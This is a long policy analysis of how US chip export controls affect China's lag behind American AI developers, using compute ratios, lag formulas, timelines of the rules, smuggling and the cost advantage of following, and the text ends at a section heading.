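Ho and colleagues measured how fast frontier models were improving, which provides a check that doesn't need separate figures for chips and methods. At their value of k, that pace requires G to be about 26, so a ratio of 8 gives 7.6 months.

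All of these efficiency figures are uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, argues that three well-known estimates of three- to fourfold a year measure different things and agree only by coincidence. Epoch AI reports a criticism that its earlier method could have overstated the growth rate by as much as nine times. The fourfold growth in physical compute may also be out of date, since Epoch AI notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. If physical compute did not grow while efficiency rose tenfold a year, G would be 10 and a ratio of 8 would mean almost 11 months.

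If G is between 12 and 40, the factor of 1.4 to 2.7 from the chip estimates means a lag of roughly one to five months. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts, tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. If their budgets are otherwise unaffected, this factor of 1.6 means a lag of 1.5 to 2.3 months.

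### Why the real lag is shorter

The average top-five American developer has about ten times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. With G between 12 and 40, the formula gives a lag of 7.5 to 11 months, whereas the ECI lag has been about six months. These values of G may be too low, but the formula also relies on assumptions that aren't quite true.

The formula assumes that the leading project in each country gets the same share of that country's compute. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%. The American chips were spread over many companies, with Google holding about 15% of the world total and OpenAI 5% to 10%. DeepSeek, in China, had barely 1%. In the group's scenario for 2027, China pools its chips in one project with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. The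 ratio between the two would then be only 1.5 to 2, and the formula would give a lag of no more than about three months. Even without such pooling, a developer can give its main training run priority over experiments and customers.

The formula also assumes that developers use equally good methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how efficiently different companies turn training compute into test scores, and the results don't divide neatly by country. By its estimates, Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's models both get six to seven times as much out of their compute as a typical small developer's, while DeepSeek's get 2.3 times as much.

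Finally, the formula leaves out copying, which can save a follower much of the compute that the leader had to spend.

### Ninety times the compute for the same score

Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025, suggests that compute alone doesn't determine a model's capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train it, almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek used to train R1. Yet in the September 2026 data, Epoch AI gives Grok 3 an ECI score of 139.1 and R1 a score of 139.7. Ho and colleagues' line would put Grok 3 about 18 points ahead.

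The main difference is that R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, while the version of Grok 3 that Epoch AI lists answers directly. DeepSeek made R1 from V3 by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. V3 scored 133.1 when it came out, so the reasoning training added almost seven points with less than a fifth more training compute. Grok-3 mini, a smaller xAI model that does reason, scores 141.0, slightly above Grok 3.

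Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning training improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as using ten times the training compute would have. The estimate excludes the extra compute a reasoning model uses each time it answers.

V3 is a fairer match for Grok 3, since neither was built to reason at length. Grok 3 beats the original V3 by six points and its March 2025 update by two. Both leads are far short of 18, so xAI seems to have got unusually little from its chips. A few months later, OpenAI's GPT-5 outscored xAI's Grok 4 with about an eighth of the training compute, although Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative. Both companies are American, so the controls can't explain that difference.

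The comparison shows that a developer can waste a large advantage in compute, and that one new training method can substitute for many chips. It doesn't show that compute is worthless. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. With that much variation, one could choose a pair of models to support almost any view.

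### What hundreds of models show

Mertens and colleagues avoid this problem by using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Other things being equal, a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Compute explained about a third of the differences among all the models, but 77% to 88% of the performance of the best ones. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

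This is the strongest statistical support for the compute explanation, but it has weaknesses at the frontier, where it matters most. The paper measures frontier progress from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much training compute. But GPT-4, which was already out when Meta released Llama 2, scores almost 13 points higher than Llama 2 on the ECI. Measured from GPT-4, the growth in compute would be closer to 190-fold. Both ratios also rely on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute.

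Extra compute also raised scores less than half as much among the larger models from major developers as among the smaller ones. By my arithmetic from the paper's regression, using the rate for larger models means compute explains about 70% of the improvement between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, down from more than 100%.

The study also leaves out reasoning models, because nobody had good data on the compute they use when answering. Mertens and colleagues report that adding ten of them made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale, although compute remained the largest factor. There is similar evidence from Chinese models of 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, scores more than six points above R1, released less than ten months earlier, with almost the same training compute. Converted to compute at Ho and colleagues' rate, that is an efficiency gain of about sevenfold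 a year, in line with recent estimates for the industry. Chinese developers evidently kept pace on methods, whether they invented, copied or bought them.

### Does the advantage wear off?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that diminishing returns will eventually let poor developers catch up with rich ones. They compare a company whose spending on compute grows 3.6-fold every year with one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The rich company's advantage in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because it has less and less loss left to remove.

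Chinese developers' budgets aren't fixed, so the relevant case is one in which both sides' budgets grow and the ratio between them stays the same. At a constant ratio of 8, the Chinese model's removable loss is always 38% higher than the American model's. The absolute difference shrinks as both losses approach zero, so China would appear to be catching up if the gap were measured in loss. The lag in months would stay the same, because it depends only on R and G.

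In their follow-up paper, Fogelson and colleagues prove a general version of this. On any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100, the gap between developers eventually closes even if one side's compute grows much faster. On measures without a maximum, the gap can persist or widen. In their example, one software engineer has an AI write short pieces of code and wants each piece to be correct, so the cheaper model will eventually be good enough for her. Another wants to give the AI ever longer jobs and will keep benefiting from the bigger model.

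The ECI has no maximum. A constant compute ratio should produce a constant gap on it, and since 2023 the lag it measures has fluctuated without a clear trend. That fits the compute explanation, but other explanations also predict a steady lag.

### Chips for finding better methods

So far, the calculation has assumed that methods improve at the same rate regardless of chip supply. If a shortage of chips also slows that improvement, as Anthropic argues, the controls set China back further than the lag formula suggests.

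Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute was needed to develop 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. The experiments behind the transformer, the design nearly all language models now use, ran on a single machine with eight chips from 2016. A team with no more than eight H100s could have developed about half of the 36 innovations. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the improvement of methods in rival countries.

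The hardware required for a typical innovation has roughly doubled every year. On that trend, the median requirement would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. China's top five developers already average the equivalent of more than 300,000 each, so hardware is no obstacle to their trying any one of these ideas.

Computing power may still limit how many ideas a developer can try, and at what size. Barnett counted only the experiments that inventors reported for ideas that worked, which leaves out the failures and much of the later work of checking that an idea works in a large model. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good at small scale but not at large scale. Barnett also left out closed models and everything after the initial training, including reinforcement learning for reasoning.

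A developer with few chips may miss important ideas if those ideas look unremarkable until someone tries them on a large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, as Epoch AI reads the results. Two innovations whose benefits grow with compute, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data, accounted for 88% (on a logarithmic scale) of the efficiency gains up to 2023 that the team could reconstruct. The evidence is thin, however, because the team had to extrapolate from its small experiments to models about 100,000 times larger.

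These results also affect which value of G belongs in the lag formula. Chinese and American developers all use transformers, so the transformer gives neither side an advantage. If most measured efficiency gains are gains over designs that everybody has abandoned, G is smaller than the usual estimates. In the extreme case, only physical compute grows, G is 4, and a ratio of 8 gives a lag of 18 months. The actual lag is a third of that. Either methods have improved in ways that also help developers with fewer chips, or copying has shortened the lag.

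Better data is a good candidate for such an improvement. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the change in model design from GPT-2 to the much later OLMo-2 with the change in training text from a small collection of web pages to huge, carefully filtered ones. On what Patel and Han call a naive reading, better data brought most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. Epoch AI also thinks better data explains the latest gains more easily than scale does. Selecting data takes skill and money, and probably fewer advanced chips than training larger models, although developers still have to train models to find out which selection works best.

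### Can researchers replace chips?

China has many good AI researchers, and the controls would matter less if those researchers could make up for missing chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is above one, a developer can replace one input with the other fairly easily, and when it is zero, the developer needs the two in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

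Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.6, which would mean developers can easily substitute compute for researchers and vice versa. At that elasticity, a developer would use about 22% less compute per researcher if compute became 10% more expensive relative to salaries.

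But leading models also grew over the same period, so an experiment close to their size needed far more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could run, instead of measuring its raw compute, the elasticity fell to about zero. If that estimate is right, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two answers have opposite implications for China, and the data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training.

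The AI Futures Project argues that computing power matters more than research talent. In its model, AI systems multiply the research workforce by 1,000, but progress speeds up only 25-fold because experiments become the limit. It concludes that a Chinese advantage in talent of two to four times would hardly matter. That doesn't follow from its own numbers. If returns diminish at a steady rate, those numbers imply that four times the talent would make progress about 1.9 times as fast.

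In an October 2026 article from the research group Forethought, Parrack suggests that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and that this makes its research something like 1.9 times as fast. His compute ratio is well below the ratio of ten that Pilz and Khan give for the top five. Research speed rises less than compute because, although many experiments can run side by side, some have to wait for the results of others. Parrack's figures are consistent with research speed rising with the square root of compute. If that relationship holds, doubling a Chinese developer's compute would make its research about 40% faster.

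Unlike a fixed lag, an advantage in speed accumulates. If two developers started level and kept all their methods secret, the one working 1.9 times as fast would gain more than five months on the other every year. The gap on the ECI has not grown at anything like that rate since 2023. Parrack may have overestimated the effect, and his estimate depends partly on AI systems that have only recently become useful for research. But the most likely reason is that methods spread. A Chinese developer doesn't have to discover everything itself, so slower research at home sets it back much less than this calculation suggests.

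### When AI does the research

Scaling laws for initial training cover a shrinking part of what developers use chips for. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months the company's gains came from reinforcement learning and other work after initial training. Those scaling laws can't explain any of these gains, and Epoch AI finds too little public data to estimate a trend for later stages.

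Chips are scarcer for some uses than for others. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at problems, which resembles serving users. The H20 is therefore better suited to reinforcement learning than to initial training, so the shift towards reinforcement learning may have softened the effect of the controls for a while, at least for developers who bought H20s before April 2025.

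AI systems that do research could make compute more valuable again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for training and for running AI systems as researchers as separate bottlenecks, so a shortage of any one can hold up progress. Until recently, a developer short of chips could hire more people. Once AI does much of the research, the size of the workforce also depends on chips, and China's supply of human talent counts for less.

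The developer with more chips has an advantage whichever of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is right. If researchers can replace experiments, that developer can run more AI researchers and pull ahead. If they can't, experiments limit progress, and that developer can run more of them.

The size of the effect is an open question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can take over from human researchers, but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Epoch AI expects such shortages to slow AI-run research considerably, but doesn't rule out a rapid acceleration. If research speed came to depend mainly on chips and companies kept their methods secret, the lag would grow every year rather than stay at a fixed number of months, even if the compute ratio stayed constant.

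## How long does a chip rule take to show in new models?

A rule that stops the sale of new chips probably takes one to two years to affect the models a country releases, because developers keep the chips they already own and a model released today reflects purchases made a year or more ago. The delay is longer if buyers have stockpiled chips or the rule has a loophole. It was longer after the October 2022 rule. DeepSeek released V3 26 months later, in December 2024, and said it had trained the model on chips that were legal to buy under that rule.

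### From the 2022 rule to DeepSeek-V3

The first delay was in Washington. RAND says the Commerce Department realised in November 2022 that the rule had a flaw, and former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear internally by December. The department didn't fix it until October 2023. Nvidia sold the A800 to China for most of that time, and the H800 for nearly seven months, by IFP's count.

DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s for V3. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* could not confirm the number, but calculated that DeepSeek's methods would achieve the reported efficiency on that hardware. If DeepSeek bought the chips legally, it did so between spring and November 2023, 13 to 21 months before V3 came out.

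The final training run took about 57 days of that time. (IFP gives four months, which DeepSeek's figures don't support.) DeepSeek spent the rest installing the chips, running experiments and probably building other models, such as V2, released in May 2024.

Developers also release models some time after finishing them. Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang pointed out in January 2025 that test results for a preview of DeepSeek's R1 were public in November 2024, two months before the full model. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, though possibly an earlier version, six weeks before the company announced it.

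V3 is therefore good evidence about the first rule, which failed to keep near-frontier chips from DeepSeek, but almost no evidence about the October 2023 rule. RAND argues that if Commerce had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, which have 6.7 times less processing power than the H100. That would have made V3 harder to build, but not impossible. About 14,000 H20s could in principle have done the same work in the same 57 days, and Chinese customers eventually bought around 1.5 million of them.

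### Buying ahead of a rule

A rule can increase supply at first, because companies that expect a ban buy early. In December 2024, Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside their processors. The plan had leaked nearly six months earlier, and IFP reports that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth. Heim, in RAND's article on the closing gap, thought Chinese firms had enough for "the next few years". The rule would have started to limit Huawei's production around the end of 2025 by IFP's figure, but may not do so until 2027 or later by Heim's. Models trained on the affected chips would come out later still.

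A rule imposed without warning gives companies less time to stockpile chips. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, IFP had just counted 1.3 million that Chinese companies had on order, worth more than $16 billion. But about a million H20s were already in China, and the restriction did not remove those.

Smugglers react faster than developers can train a model. Smugglers had little reason to move chips on a large scale while the A800 and H800 could be sold to China legally, but industry sources told CSIS that large operations were moving H100s by early 2024. By mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of more than $100 million in sales to China. Smuggling on this scale could partly offset the October 2023 rule before the rule's effect appeared in any model.

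### Installing new chips and keeping old ones

Even buyers who face no restrictions need time to turn new chips into a working cluster. At the end of January 2025, Nvidia had only recently begun filling Blackwell orders, according to *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on the older Hopper chips, according to IFP. China's lack of Blackwell chips can't have set it back much in 2025, because most of the leading American clusters weren't using them yet either.

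The same figure shows how long installed chips stay useful. Hopper dates from 2022, so a Chinese company that bought H800s in 2023 still had a respectable training cluster at the end of 2025. Heim and Huang expected the real test to come when Chinese companies needed to upgrade or expand their data centres.

| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before a rule | Memory rule of December 2024 | Nearly six months |
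| Use of stockpiles | High-bandwidth memory in China | One year to several |
| Closing a loophole | A800 and H800 | 10 to 11 months after officials noticed it |
| Use of installed chips | Hopper | At least three years |
| Building clusters with a new chip | Blackwell | About a year |
| Final training run | DeepSeek-V3 | 57 days |
| Waiting for release | R1 and Mythos Preview | Six weeks to two months |

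These times can't simply be added up, because the stages overlap and some rules skip several of them. For a rule with no warning and no loophole, the delay is roughly a year for the missing clusters plus several months for experiments, training and release, which gives the estimate of one to two years.

Relaxing a rule also takes time to have an effect. Three months after Washington opened the way for H200 sales, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any to China, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. The Chinese models of mid-2026 therefore can't show what legal access to the H200 would do.

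Restrictions on chipmaking equipment take even longer to show, because they have to limit what factories can make before they affect the supply of chips. For years after the Netherlands blocked SMIC's purchase of an advanced machine in 2019, Chinese developers could still buy chips from Nvidia, so the weakness of Chinese factories did little to hold back their models.

### Why the effect starts small

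The chips a country has are a stock, and the chips it buys each year are a flow. Export controls on chips mostly act on the flow. (The remote-access rule of November 2026 is an exception, since it can cut developers off from rented chips they are already using.)

Suppose one country has 400 units of compute, its rival has 100, and both stocks double every year. The compute ratio stays at four. Now suppose a ban stops the rival from getting any new chips. The rival keeps its 100 units, so on the first day the ratio is still four. After a year the first country has 800 units and the ratio is eight. After two years the ratio is 16.

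The lag grows more slowly than the ratio. If the larger country's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, including gains from better methods, each doubling of the ratio adds 3.3 months to the lag. The table compares a complete ban with a leaky one, under which smuggling, rental and domestic production still let the smaller country's stock grow by half each year.

| Years after the ban | Larger country's stock | Ratio, complete ban | Months added to lag | Ratio, leaky ban | Months added to lag |
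|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 800 | 8 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 16 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3,200 | 32 | 10 | 9.5 | 4.2 |

The leaky ban is closer to what has happened. After three years it raises the ratio to 2.4 times what it would otherwise have been, within the range of 1.4 to 2.7 estimated for the actual controls. The table leaves out the time needed to build clusters and train models, so the added months would appear in released models later than the table shows.

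The unrestricted country's stock grows so fast partly because of new generations of chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* found that the processing power of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years at the 16-bit precision common in AI, while their prices took about five years to double, so a dollar buys twice as much processing power every two years. A buyer restricted to chips below a fixed legal limit misses most of that improvement. FAI made this argument in 2025, noting that the limit set in October 2023 would exclude more and better chips each year.

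Old chips fall behind more slowly at some tasks. Memory bandwidth, which matters most for serving users, took more than three years to double. Newer chips also use less electricity for the same work. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. The savings matter a great deal to a company short of power, but Chinese developers generally have plenty, and FAI concedes that they can pay for the extra electricity in the short run.

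FAI also expects China's stockpiled chips to wear out, but gives no failure rate. Wear probably matters less than the larger country's expansion. If a tenth of the smaller country's chips failed every year under the complete ban, the ratio after three years would be 44 instead of 32. These failures would add half a month to the lag each year, while the larger country's expansion would add 3.3 months.

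### Is "not yet" an excuse?

People can explain away any result by saying the effect is still to come, unless they also say when they expect it. FAI's advice that export controls "require patience" is reasonable, but someone defending a policy that didn't work at all could say the same.

The delay is real, though, and a claim about it can be tested once it includes a date and a size. CFR forecasts that the best American chips will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. That forecast includes both, but it is about chips, and people could argue for years about what it implies for models.

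A forecast about models has to predict a change in the lag that is large enough to notice. Epoch AI found that after 2023 the lag varied between four and 14 months, so a forecast that it will grow from six months to eight is hardly worth checking. The leaky ban in the example would take more than two years to add even three months to the lag. Forecasters also have to state how well they expect the government to enforce the rules.

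Few of the forecasts from 2024 and 2025 meet these conditions.

| Forecast | Date | What was supposed to happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | October 2024 | The gap widens | 2026 |
| Heim and Huang | January 2025 | The controls bite when data centres need upgrading or expanding | No date |
| FAI | January 2025 | The controls bind increasingly | "In the years ahead" |
| Allen (CSIS) | March 2025 | The greatest effects come with the next tenfold to thousandfold increases in compute | No date |
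| Egan | July 2025 | The gap "should widen" if technical trends hold | No date |
| Miller (AI Frontiers) | July 2025 | The gap in chip access might grow, and American models might pull ahead | One to two years |

Xu (2024) gave the clearest date in the title *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026* and tied the forecast to the arrival of Blackwell. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, gave a direction and a condition but no figure. Miller, in AI Frontiers, gave a period running until the summer of 2027 and thought the trend of the previous three years pointed the other way.

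No broad index showed the gap between Chinese and American models clearly widening in 2026. The lag on the ECI stayed at about six months from December 2025 to August 2026. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) described the gap between the two countries' best models as almost completely closed. In October, the South Korean newspaper article *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had come within three points of the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index.

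The closest thing to evidence of a wider gap is a one-month increase in the lag Epoch AI measures between open and closed models, which is too small to be conclusive. Even the nine-month lag that Ahmed warned of in November would be well within the range seen since 2023.

Supporters can fairly reply that the government didn't keep up the pressure. Asia Society describes 14 months of significant loosening under the Trump administration, including new licences for the H20 and H200. Egan assumed that the controls would increasingly hinder China, so a supporter could argue that 2026 didn't test the forecast. But an untested forecast isn't evidence that the controls work, either. The loosening also explains less than it seems to, because hardly any H200s had reached China by the summer.

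Heim and Huang were more specific, expecting a significant effect on Chinese frontier models if the next generation needed 100,000 chips for training. The average top-five Chinese developer now has the equivalent of 130,000 B300s, each much faster than the chips of early 2025, although these are spread over many sites and also used for other work. The largest Chinese companies have therefore passed that threshold at least in total chips, partly through smuggling and rental.

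"Too early to tell" is no longer a good answer for the October 2023 rule. Three years have passed, and the stages suggest that an effect should show within two. Supporters can still argue that leaks weakened the rule, or that China's lag would have shrunk faster without it, but either argument needs its own evidence. "Too early to tell" is still reasonable for more recent rules. But if every amendment restarts the waiting period, it will always be too early to judge the controls as a whole, so forecasts need to be tied to a particular rule.

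## How much cheaper is it to follow than to lead?

A developer that matches a model a year after its release probably needs between a third and a sixtieth of the training compute the leader used. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives this as the range of published estimates. If following takes so little compute, a country with far fewer chips can stay within months of the leader, and China's short lag is poor evidence for or against the controls.

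### What a follower saves

A leader pays for experiments that disappoint, and its rivals learn from the results for free. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of its time. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, it scored 2.09, below the 2.16 scored by o1-mini, a much smaller reasoning model that OpenAI had released five months earlier. Without paying for a run of that size, anyone could conclude that reasoning training was a better use of chips than a bigger model.

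Followers can also learn from a leader's successes, even when the leader keeps the method secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. By November, DeepSeek had a preview of its own reasoning model, R1. A developer that knows something is possible can better decide how to use its chips, though DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea.

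Labs often publish their methods. DeepSeek, for example, published MLA, a technique that cuts by 93% the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. MLA spread across the industry within a year, according to Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), an account of a visit by American AI specialists to 14 Chinese AI and robotics labs.

Employees who change jobs bring unpublished knowledge with them. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists staff returning to China among the American sources of Chinese capability. The effect is hard to measure but could be large. According to Huxiu, several Chinese labs adopt a change only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%. If the gains multiply, a recruit who remembers four such changes could double a lab's efficiency.

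Waiting also makes the same work cheaper. The price of processing power halves every two years, so a year's delay saves about 30%. Free software improves too. Jin and colleagues cite vLLM, an open-source program for running models, which lets the same chips handle two to four times as many requests. The controls deny Chinese developers much of the saving on hardware, but not the saving on software.

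Finally, a follower can start from open weights. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ to train the May 2025 version of R1, including the training of V3. V3 is free to download, so another company could build its own reasoning model on it and skip about 85% of the computation.

### The price of using a model and the cost of training one

The best-known recent estimate of falling AI costs is about using models, not training them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model cost an average of 30 cents per question when scoring 75% on a graduate-level science test. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally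 well for 0.04 cents per question.

The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge more for something nobody else offers. A falling price can reflect competition, cheaper chips or investors' willingness to cover losses, as well as better methods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall in price at 5- to 10-fold, of which better algorithms account for only about threefold.

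Training costs can fall while the cost of use rises. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and used about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model cost more to use because it wrote much longer answers.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of the yearly fall in training compute rises from sixfold to ninefold if one tracks the models with the most efficient methods instead of those with the highest scores. They exclude models they know to be distilled, but a follower has no reason to avoid distillation if it lowers costs.

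*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post, addresses the follower's situation more directly. For each level of performance, its author found the least compute anyone had used to reach it and calculated how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold.

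There are good reasons to think these rates are too high. Newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and reasoning models use some of their compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Always picking the model with the lowest estimated training compute also favors models whose compute has been underestimated. Even so, one commenter who raised some of these objections agreed that the older standard figure of threefold a year was too low for catching up.

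### With an eighth of the compute

Suppose that last year's best model took $100 million worth of compute to train, and that a follower can spend an eighth of that, $12.5 million. Suppose also that chip prices haven't changed. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, matching that model now costs about $17 million, slightly more than the follower can spend. If it falls 20-fold, matching it costs $5 million, and the follower could have afforded it months ago.

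| Yearly fall in training compute for a fixed capability | Cost of matching last year's $100 million model | Lag with an eighth of the compute, if the follower's compute stays fixed | Lag if both sides' compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $33 million | 23 months | 10 months |
| Sixfold | $17 million | 14 months | 7.9 months |
| 20-fold | $5 million | 8.3 months | 5.7 months |
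| 60-fold | $1.7 million | 6.1 months | 4.6 months |

The last column is more realistic because Chinese developers keep adding chips. With a 20-fold fall, a compute ratio of 8 gives a lag of 5.7 months and a ratio of 10 gives 6.3, close to the six months on the ECI. Needing less compute to follow than to lead could therefore explain why China's lag is shorter than most estimates of general progress in methods imply. The match doesn't prove this, because the 20-fold rate is so uncertain that almost any lag between three months and a year would have fitted it.

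Two DeepSeek models have matched American ones with about an eighth of the training compute, and sooner than the table suggests. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 slightly outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was six months older and had taken eight times as much compute to train. The May 2025 version of R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after its release, again with about an eighth of the compute. The first case implies that the compute needed falls 55-fold a year and the second implies several thousandfold, so they can't both reflect a general trend. The compute figures for the American models are also outsiders' estimates.

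Press reports describe a similar difference in cost. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) puts the training cost of leading Chinese models at roughly a tenth of their rivals'. Huxiu reports that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much capability from their compute as scaling laws predict, and says the chip shortage forced them to be efficient. Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), also thinks necessity led Chinese developers to make attention, a computationally demanding step in language models, about ten times cheaper.

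That is the adaptation explanation, and some of these savings surely come from inventions. But developers with plenty of chips have achieved similar savings when they followed another developer. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open model that came within about a point of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the ECI using a seventh as much training compute. OpenAI had no chip shortage on the scale of DeepSeek's, but it had six more months than Anthropic and stronger models of its own to learn from.

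### Open weights in both directions

In 2023 and 2024, American companies helped Chinese developers a good deal by releasing free models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 11 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek later used for V3. The Llama model scored 2.6 points higher on the ECI than Qwen2-72B, an open model Alibaba had released the month before. Chinese developers built extensively on free American models. Jin and colleagues found that the best adaptations by other developers repeatedly matched or beat the original models on benchmarks, especially among small models.

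Chinese open models then overtook American ones. Alibaba released more than 100 open models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and that December DeepSeek-V3 scored four points above Llama 3.1 405B. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b the following August, it scored five points below an open Qwen model from July. American open weights may therefore explain part of China's early catching up, but they can't explain much of the short lag since 2025, because the best Chinese developers already had better models of their own.

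Chinese open weights now save money mainly for other followers, in China and elsewhere. They are less useful to the leading American companies, which already have stronger models but can still adopt the published methods.

Some Chinese firms have begun to keep their best models closed. Alibaba offered Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in the spring of 2026 only through its own service. But Jin and colleagues describe Z.ai and Moonshot as having become more open. In April 2026 Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 2.5 points higher than Qwen 3.6 Plus, so other developers could still use China's best model. If Moonshot and DeepSeek also closed their best models, smaller Chinese developers would have to pay for much more of their own training. China's lag behind the US might hardly change at first, because it depends only on the best Chinese model.

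### Why a short lag says little about the controls

When the compute needed to match a given capability falls quickly, very different chip supplies produce similar lags. If it falls 20-fold a year and available compute grows fourfold a year, a country lags by 3 months when the leader has 3 times its compute, 5.7 months at 8 times and 8.2 months at 20 times. The measured lag has swung by more than that 5.2-month range since 2023, so one can barely tell from it whether a country has a third of America's compute or a twentieth. The controls may have multiplied the compute ratio by 1.4 to 2.7, which at these rates would add about one to three months to the lag.

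The effect could be smaller still. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it absorbs a fixed share d of the remaining gap each month through diffusion, meaning the spread of knowledge from the leader. Suppose for simplicity that all speeds are constant and that the follower's own research is s times as fast as the leader's progress. The gap stops changing when diffusion supplies the rest of the leader's speed, which happens at

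lag = (1 − s) / d

In Gan's example, d is 10.6% a month and s is about 0.13, so the lag settles at about eight months. It would be a little over nine months if the follower did no research of its own, and about seven if the follower doubled its research speed. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, 1.4 to 2.7 times the compute would shorten the lag by less than a month.

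Gan's numbers describe a scenario and aren't measurements. He chose them to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that stopped. They imply that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. In a simpler version of the calculation, that share is 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. Nobody has seen a leading developer stop for a year, so there is no direct way to check that judgement.

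Neither calculation shows that the controls failed, because a follower still needs chips. In the table, a follower whose compute stopped growing would go from 5.7 to 8.3 months behind at the 20-fold rate, and from 7.9 to 14 months behind at the sixfold rate.

### What copying can't do

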